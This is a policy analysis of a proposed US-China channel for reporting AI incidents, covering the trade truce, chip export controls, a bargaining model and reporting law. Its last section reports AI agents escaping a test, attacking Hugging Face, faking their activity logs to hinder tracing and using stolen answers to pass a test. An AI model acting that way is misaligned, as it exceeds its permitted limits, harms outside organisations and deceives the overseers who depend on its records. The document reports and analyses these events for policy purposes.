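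This system needs little trust. A government that suspects cheating can restore its tariff, and if officials do nothing, the suspensions lapse on a date both sides know.

### An AI notice as a trade concession

A duty to notify the other side of AI incidents would fit badly into this system.

Negotiators can set $30 billion of toys and appliances against $30 billion of maize and medical devices, but they can't put a dollar value on a warning about a runaway AI agent. That need not prevent a deal on AI notices, because the truce already contains exchanges that nobody could price. The two sides traded concessions on the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls, both licensing rules, because each badly wanted the other's rule gone.

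The fentanyl deal is an even better counterexample, because it shows that the truce can include a promise about public safety. But Washington had already imposed a tariff over fentanyl, which it could reduce when China acted, and it has no such tariff over AI incidents. The fentanyl promise also bound only China, which agreed to restrict chemicals in return for tariff relief. An AI duty would require both governments to report, and the American companies that build the most advanced models might well have more to report than their Chinese rivals. Beijing could offer its own notices in exchange, but Washington might consider them less valuable. The AI concession China most wants is access to chips, which American negotiators have kept out of the talks.

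Hidden breaches are a more serious problem. Both countries publish customs data, which is how Reuters could calculate the shortfall in farm purchases. Bessent could likewise say in September that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods. No comparable public data would show that a government had failed to report an AI incident. The victim of an attack might identify the source, or a journalist might learn of an accident, but neither can be relied on. American companies also face a free press and congressional hearings, so a concealed American incident would probably come out sooner than a Chinese one. An American negotiator might therefore think that only the United States would really have to keep a commitment to report.

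Withholding incident notices would also work poorly as retaliation. When a government restores a tariff, its own consumers pay part of the cost, but it gains leverage because the other side's exporters lose sales. A government that stops sending incident notices makes its rival more likely to mistake its next accident for an attack. Governments might still close a channel during a quarrel. China cut off military contacts over Taiwan in 2022, although those contacts made both armed forces safer. If an incident channel were attached to the truce, it could close when the truce broke down, during the kind of dispute in which the two governments would most need it.

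The truce's short deadlines make this worse. Companies can plan shipments around a two-month tariff suspension, but if a notification duty had to be renewed every two months, either side could demand something in return each time.

### Which ministries would have to do the work

Trump's executive order assigns the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative to monitor conditions under the tariff emergency, in consultation with the State Department. The Treasury and the Trade Representative also report to Trump on whether China is keeping its promises. The order names the homeland security secretary and the national security adviser among the officials to consult about further action. It does not name the Pentagon or any intelligence agency.

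The security agencies would probably know most about a serious AI incident. The National Security Agency watches foreign networks, the FBI investigates break-ins at American companies, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks. The trade agencies would probably know less. The Commerce Department is a partial exception because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but the centre does not run the response to an attack.

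China's commerce ministry handles most of the daily work of the trade talks under He Lifeng. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public AI services and oversees the national centre that responds to computer emergencies. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence. As a vice premier, He Lifeng has no authority over the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

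Bessent and He could therefore agree that each side will report serious incidents but be unable to make the agencies with the information hand it over. Intelligence officials would have good reason to refuse, since a warning can reveal how they learned of an incident. Only the two presidents can overrule them. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, and Trump can give orders to every American agency involved.

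A president can give a department outside the trade team written orders to keep checking China's compliance, as Trump did for the fentanyl deal. His order required the homeland security secretary to report to him on whether China was restricting the chemicals. No comparable order for AI incidents is public.

### Phase One, a binding agreement that failed

The Phase One agreement, which ended the first round of Trump's trade war with China, is the best evidence on whether a binding text would work better than the truce. Trump and Liu He, then the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade, signed it in Washington on 15 January 2020, and it took effect a month later. Unlike the truce, it was a single signed text with precise obligations and a procedure for disputes.

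China promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services above their 2017 level by at least $200 billion over two years, with $76.7 billion of that in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research centre, calculated that this meant $502.4 billion of purchases in total. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57%, which was less than if it had kept buying at its 2017 level. It came closest on farm goods, with 83% of the target, and did worst on energy, with 37%.

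The dispute procedure gave the United States little it didn't already have. A complaint would go from working-level officials to the deputy level, and then to the US Trade Representative and the Chinese vice premier, with no arbitrator. If the talks failed, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations or take some other proportionate measure. If the other side believed this was done in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement. Washington never formally used the procedure over the missed purchases. In October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, the Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept its Phase One promises. It was opened under the same American law that would have allowed tariffs without any agreement.

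Binding promises between these two governments can have some effect. China did much better on promises that its officials could keep by changing a rule than on promises to buy goods. In October 2020 the US government reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving American plants to export meat. The purchase promises were harder to keep because the pandemic began within weeks of the signing and disrupted trade everywhere, and because a government cannot easily make companies buy goods they don't need.

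A duty to report AI incidents is closer to the technical commitments, because a government that knows of an incident can decide to send a notice. But an American exporter can see whether China has approved its plant, while Washington might never learn that China had failed to send a notice. I think the precision of the Phase One targets matters more than their legal status. Bown could calculate 57% because the text included figures and dates. If an AI agreement specified which events to report and within how many hours, each side could identify a breach by the other once an incident came to light, even if the agreement were only a political commitment. Under a binding promise to report "serious" incidents, the two governments would argue about which incidents counted as serious.

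### Whether the trade talks helped or hurt

But the same trade officials brought the AI channel to the September summit. Bessent discussed it with the Chinese side while extending the truce. Three days after the summit, China's commerce ministry listed the AI dialogue and the channel among the results of the trade consultations, along with tariffs, coal and financial services, according to News' *China, US agree to reciprocal tariff cuts on $30B worth of goods* (2026).

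One can read this as a success for the trade talks, which continued although the separate AI talks in Geneva had lapsed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees farm trade as an easier place to start than AI or chips. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that early results there could build trust. If he is right, the soybean trade may have helped make the AI channel possible.

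The trade talks may also be why the promise has so little detail. In the week of the summit, the same officials drew up lists of products for tariff cuts, and on 27 September the White House published working procedures for the Board of Trade. The procedures put Bessent, Greer and He in charge and require their deputies to meet at least once a quarter, while the AI channel got only one sentence. Trade officials know how to write tariff lists, and they had little reason to risk a tariff deal by arguing over what counts as an AI incident, especially when that argument could quickly turn to chips.

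The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because they had months to prepare the Board of Trade and much less time to prepare the AI channel. The two governments agreed on the board in May, and the US Trade Representative asked for public comments on it in June (USTR, 2026). The tariff terms are detailed, but the governments have not yet lowered any tariffs under the $30 billion plan.

The channel probably exists because of the trade talks, since no other official talks between the two governments were ready to take it up. Lack of time explains the thin wording in September, but it explains less each month, because the Board of Trade has met since then and neither government has named an office for AI incidents. The trade negotiators could open the subject, but they probably cannot settle it unless officials from the security agencies take part.

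### Strains on the truce

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that the emergency powers law Trump had used did not allow him to impose tariffs. This removed the legal basis for both the tariff he had suspended for China and the fentanyl tariff he had cut. Beijing kept its 24-percentage-point retaliatory tariff suspended, although the American tariff that had prompted it no longer existed.

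Trump has been rebuilding the tariffs under other laws. He first used a provision that allows tariffs for 150 days, then imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries over forced labour, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). On 25 November his administration proposed tariffs on China and 13 other economies over excess manufacturing capacity. China's main rate would be 20%, matching the emergency tariffs it faced before the ruling, as Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) shows. The increase would be about 7.5 points, since China already pays the forced-labour duties.

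The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* reports that the two leaders agreed to a 20% limit in their truce. But the proposal would also let Washington impose a rate of up to 40% if it finds that China is not engaging adequately, according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026). The new law takes longer to use than the old one because it requires an investigation, public comments and a hearing. The hearings begin on 25 January, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), two weeks after the truce expires, so Washington will be negotiating an extension while the higher rate is only a threat.

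In the November 2026 midterm elections, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They campaigned partly on the cost of living, so they have little reason to want a new tariff war. But many of them want tougher limits on chip exports, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks Beijing is expecting trouble. Republican losses in farm states could also push Trump towards a quick deal on agriculture. Such a deal might help to extend the truce, but it would not advance an AI security commitment and could leave negotiators less time to work on one.

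On 30 November the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies that China's business environment had deteriorated significantly. Their advisory mentioned possible restrictions on leaving the country and penalties for obeying American sanctions, the Associated Press reported. China's commerce ministry called it "malicious smearing". The warning is awkward for Greer, the Trade Representative, because he also helps run the truce and the Board of Trade.

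China's strongest means of pressure is its supply of minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The White House overstated China's concessions in 2025 when it claimed that new general licences amounted to the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. Ordinary licensing rules remain in force, as does the ban on sales to American military users, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research centre, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In early November Greer was still pressing He for "concrete actions" on rare earths and farm purchases, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

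So far Beijing has held back. In mid-November its commerce ministry said new American chip restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but about a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. The ministry has also said it expects the two sides to work towards another extension of the truce through high-level meetings before the end of the year.

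The published texts do not tie the AI channel to the truce's deadline, so the promise to build it would still stand if the truce collapsed on 10 January. But Bessent and He would then be fighting a tariff war, and neither government has publicly put anyone else in charge of the AI dialogue.

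## How chip export controls work, and why Beijing ties them to AI safety talks

American export controls require companies to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips, or the means of making them, to China. The Trump administration has bargained with some of these controls in its trade talks with China, but Greer said they were not on the agenda in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. Beijing keeps raising the controls. Its delegation turned the 2024 Geneva meeting towards them, and the Chinese government protested again in November 2026, when Washington tightened them shortly before an AI safety session that both governments had promised.

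### What needs a licence

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000. The main threshold for a licence is 4,800, and a lower one applies to chips with high performance relative to their area.

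The first version of the rules was also based on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia modified its chips for the Chinese market so that they needed no licence, and it did so again when Washington updated the rules a year later, according to Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight*.

AI chips need fast access to data, so they sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024 the bureau added this memory to the controls, along with more chipmaking equipment and software, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. The limits on equipment may matter most in the long run, because China would not need American licences if it could make its own advanced chips.

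Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American law still covers them because the factories use American technology. Whoever ships a chip must apply for any licence required, whether that is the original exporter, a dealer re-shipping it from another country, or a company passing it to a new user in the same country. Before November 2026, these companies needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

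### Smuggling and renting

A smuggler can avoid the controls by having a company abroad order chips, supposedly for its own data centre, and then ship them to China. Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials are investigating whether it broke the export rules. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and later referred the case to the Justice Department, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it illegally shipped advanced chips to China.

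Chinese companies could also rent the chips, which was easier and seemed to be legal. In October 2023 the bureau barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether the ban covered selling that entity computing time, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Earlier guidance suggested that the ban did not cover such sales, because the bureau had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not sending its customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

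American chips filled data centres in South-East Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of that capacity was for American companies, but he thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

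In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close the gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and several allies objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not publish a replacement for another eighteen months.

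### The H200, a chip China may buy but mostly doesn't

Trump has changed his mind about chip sales more than once. In spring 2025 he restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and by July his officials were allowing sales again. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration was easing its approach to controls as it looked for leverage in the trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the renewed H20 sales were part of a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

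In December 2025 he went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Until January 2026 the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. It then began to consider them case by case, subject to conditions. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists them. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen its own customers. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology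 ecosystem".

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips held there were already in China.

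Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Divided among the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or has yet to record them.

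On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its terms.

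A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or the full power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two estimates are compatible, since Nvidia's newest chips each have more than twice the TPP of an H200.

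The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese company, the operator must apply for a licence. Operators that were already renting out capacity this way have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Those without one by 17 February 2027 face export restrictions.

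| How a Chinese company might get computing power | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips | barred |
| Buy H200s | licence needed, decided case by case |
| Rent up to 12 million TPP in a foreign data centre | no licence needed under the remote access rule |
| Rent more than that | licence needed, decided case by case |
| Rent any amount solely to recommend products or posts to users | no licence, but someone must file for the exemption |

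Another part of the rule targets smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. American cloud companies in Malaysia will therefore get chips more easily than local competitors.

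Enforcement depends largely on what companies know about their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip supplier must keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether a customer is ultimately Chinese-owned, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This should catch careless sellers, but a determined buyer could still hide behind a front company or spread its rentals across several data centres. The bureau adds up capacity only where data centres are linked, so the buyer would have to use unlinked ones, which would hinder training one large model more than running many copies of a finished one. Because the rule governs exports, it also does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States.

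The bureau may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bureau now also claims that the 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. If those assertions hold up, companies that followed the bureau's guidance could face penalties for doing so.

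### Treasury against Commerce

In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

Three days before the rule came out, Bessent criticised the Commerce Department on television. He said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The day before his remarks, The New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

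Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that American companies should be allowed to sell to China. He resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy drove the administration to issue the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since a rule this long and technical takes more than four days to write and the Commerce Department had been promising a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

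Bessent and Trump have described the policy inconsistently. Bessent said on 13 November that Trump had made it clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". That would rule out the H200, which the Commerce Department had been licensing since January. A week later, Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports and pointed to a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, Mint reports. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that the Chinese would then "make them themselves", according to KJZZ.

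Bessent leads the AI dialogue, but the Commerce Department issues the export licences and has been more willing to allow sales. This makes it hard for Chinese negotiators to know what Washington might concede.

### What each government thinks the controls are for

Supporters of the controls in Washington want to keep America's lead in AI for as long as possible. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that the controls "buy us critical time in a race we can't afford to lose". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the November rule would help protect that lead and that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

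On this view, a lead in computing power is itself a safeguard. The bureau says China could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or run coordinated cyber-espionage, but can't train or run such models at scale without the chips. A large lead would also give American companies time to delay a dangerous model, since no Chinese rival would be only a few weeks behind.

Opponents of strict controls also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they expect the controls to undermine that lead. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued in 2025 that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will develop their own and could eventually pull ahead. Beijing's decision to hold back purchases of the H200 weakens his case somewhat, because China is now developing its own chips even when American ones are for sale.

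Whichever side is right about the lead, a lead does not prevent accidents at American companies. OpenAI had all the chips it could legally buy when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A lead also does not guarantee that a company will use the extra time for safety, because its closest competitor may be another American company. The controls may reduce the danger from Chinese systems, but Washington would still need a way to explain an American accident to Beijing.

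China's government describes the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also said it hoped Washington would return to resolving differences through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

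Neither statement mentioned the AI dialogue. The clearest account of how Beijing connects the two subjects is still Jake Sullivan's remark to the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials fear a trap. Their suspicion has some logic, because if both countries agreed not to build systems above a certain level, the leader would keep the systems it already had and its rival would have to stop before catching up. Safety talks would then add to the chip controls' effect of holding China back.

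That is a good reason to distrust a treaty limiting AI, but a weaker reason to refuse an incident channel, which would not stop China from building anything. Reporting an incident could still hurt China, though. If the report described the model involved, the Americans might work out that a company had trained it on smuggled or rented chips.

### A bargaining model

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another. A small model, using only invented figures, shows when China would benefit from refusing a channel until Washington lifted the controls.

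Suppose that a channel is worth v to each side, and that lifting the controls is worth 10 to China and costs the United States 12. China can accept the channel by itself and gain v. Or it can hold out for a package of the channel and the chips, worth 10 + v, which Washington will grant with probability p. If Washington refuses, China gets nothing. Holding out is the better choice when

p(10 + v) > v, which is the same as p > v / (10 + v).

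The more China values the channel, the more confident it must be of getting the package before it risks the channel by holding out. If the channel is worth 3, China should hold out when it sees more than a 23% chance of success. At a value of 8, the threshold rises to 44%.

| Value of the channel (v) | Value to China of lifting the controls | China holds out if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.23 |
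| 8 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.62 |

With these figures, the United States should never agree to the package. It would gain v and lose 12, leaving it 9 worse off when v is 3 and 4 worse off when v is 8. If Beijing knew this, it would put p at zero and accept the channel at once. Holding out makes sense only if Beijing thinks Washington might lose less than 12, or might become frightened enough to value a channel at more than 12.

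In the model, any of three changes could explain why a separate deal became possible in 2026. First, China may have come to value a channel more after seeing Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. This fits the timing, but the evidence that China was alarmed is mostly second-hand. Second, China may have lost hope of trading the channel for chips. Greer's statement before the September talks that the controls were not on the agenda supports this explanation. But Trump had loosened the controls twice in the previous fifteen months, the first time as part of a trade deal, and a Chinese official could reasonably have expected him to do it again.

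The third explanation is that American chips had become less valuable to Beijing. If lifting the controls were worth 5 instead of 10, China would need a 38% chance of success to justify holding out over a channel worth 3. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s supports this explanation. But the H200 is an older chip, and Beijing's protests in November suggest that it still cares about some of the restrictions. It may want Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad while domestic chipmakers keep the home market. Memory and chipmaking equipment probably matter more to Beijing than the H200, since Chinese chipmakers need both.

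American alarm could also have had the opposite effect. When Washington returned to the idea of a channel after Mythos, Beijing might have demanded more in return because it thought the Americans now wanted one badly. There is no public sign that it did.

The model's biggest simplification is that it treats a refusal as final, when China can refuse a channel this year and accept one next year. Suppose China holds out for the package, fails to get it, and can still accept a later channel worth three quarters as much as one now. With v at 8, China then needs only a 17% chance of getting the package to make holding out worthwhile, instead of 44%. China loses little by waiting if the offer stays open, which may help explain why it made no move towards a channel in 2024.

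The model also assumes that China must stop asking for chips if it accepts a channel. But in September China agreed only to establish a channel. It can keep asking for chips while it discusses protocols, and slow the discussions if it gets no chips. China may not have chosen between the model's two options yet.

The other assumptions also matter but are easier to fix. The two countries may not value a channel equally. Washington could relax some of the controls without lifting them all, or offer something other than chips, such as lower tariffs. Case-by-case licensing would suit a bargain because Washington could approve a few more data centres each month and stop if China did not do its part.

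### Leverage or obstacle

There is no public evidence that Washington has offered to relax the controls or threatened to tighten them to get a channel, though people who think the controls give it leverage would expect it to. Trump was not asking for AI safety talks when he eased the limits on the H20 and the H200, and none followed until the alarm over Mythos. Neither government has announced a chip concession in return for the September promise.

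Export controls can work as leverage. In 2025 Washington eased the H20 limits, and later suspended the Affiliates Rule, in deals that also eased China's restrictions on rare earth exports. According to the Reuters report in Republic World, the two governments also negotiated the H200 licensing arrangement. But Washington has not shown that it wants an incident channel enough to ease chip controls in exchange for one.

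The controls may have helped less directly. Chinese laboratories with fewer chips are more likely to fall behind, and a government whose companies can't build something like Mythos might be more eager to hear about its dangers from Washington. This is plausible, but no Chinese official has publicly said so.

The opposite claim, that the controls prevent a channel, fits the May 2024 Geneva talks well, but it doesn't easily explain why China agreed to a channel in September 2026, when the main controls on chips, memory and equipment were all in force. Washington was licensing the H200 by then, which arguably made the controls looser than in May 2024, but this can't have been much of an incentive for Beijing to cooperate, because it was turning most of those chips away.

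It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that the controls may let the two governments promise a channel but still stop them from building one. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted on 17 November that the dispute over the new rule might affect the coming AI dialogue. No report of that session had appeared by 4 December. But Beijing did not cancel the summit with Trump over the rule, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of reports from Singapore. Trade officials also held their farm talks afterwards. Beijing would probably have protested more openly if it had postponed the AI session because of the rule.

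The dispute will probably come up again soon, because the trade truce expires on 10 January and the data centres that already serve Chinese companies need their licences by 17 February. If the Commerce Department refuses most of those licences and China still names an office to receive incident notices, even the narrower claim will look weak.

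## How an incident notice would travel from a laboratory to the other government

Even if the dispute over chips ended tomorrow, a warning about an AI incident would still take several steps to reach the other government and get a reply. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computer systems. The company would have to notice the break-in, trace it to its own agent, and tell the US government. Officials would then judge whether it was serious enough to pass on, agree on what they could reveal, and send a notice. Someone in Beijing would have to check the notice and answer it. A warning from a Chinese laboratory to Washington would go through the same seven steps.

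The incident channel would carry only the notice and the other government's reply. Companies do most of the work that comes before a notice, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists their absence from the talks as one reason to doubt that the system will be used effectively. In two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, much of the delay came before any government could have sent a notice, because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

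### Noticing the event

The company running the agent acts first. It needs records of what its agents do, and staff who can tell a dangerous escape from odd behaviour in a test. OpenAI had both to some extent. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent use the board a month before the alert. The staff on call decided the test could continue, and two weeks after the alert the agents attacked Hugging Face.

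The alarm had worked, but the people who read it misjudged it, which is easy to do in a company that runs many fast tests at once and constantly sees strange behaviour. The monitoring may also have been weak. A source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

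Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes a harsher view. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he filed a lawsuit on 16 November alleging that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape, and that he called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that every major laboratory has found the same problem. Its rivals' disclosures give that some support. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, and Meta has reported a testing incident.

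Sometimes no company is monitoring how a model is used. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the developer would have no records of the attack, and the Chinese government would probably hear about it from the victim.

### Finding out whose agent it was

A company usually has records of its own agents' activity but not of the intrusion as the victim saw it, and the victim usually has only the latter. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were its own. According to The Straits Times, the two companies first spoke about the attack on or around that day, and the FBI already knew of it by then. The research organisation METR found that the agents had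 made the search harder by faking parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's description of its report.

In this case the victim knew first and the responsible company last, the reverse of what the American plan assumes. A useful channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as notices. Beijing could send the times of an intrusion and the addresses it came from, and ask whether any American laboratory recognised them. Washington would then have to ask several companies, none of which has a specific duty under AI law to search its records within hours. Beijing would also have to admit that someone had broken into a ministry, which it might prefer to keep quiet.

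### Telling a government in the United States

Even after a company knows that its agent is responsible for an incident, the law may not require the company to tell anyone. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main reporting duties come from the states.

California's came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

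- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

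The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers. They add that the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But they found it hard to say that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by contrast, says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to produce that behaviour.

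California's emergency office reached the same practical result. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The legislator who chairs the privacy committee said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, and a break-in without injuries could fall outside both those laws and California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the legal analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also requires outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

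The nearest federal duty comes from a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, which requires serious cyber incidents to be reported to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule that the agency had postponed to 2026, and it falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. An American power company attacked by a Chinese AI agent might have to report, but the law does not address an American laboratory whose agent attacks a power company in China.

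| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
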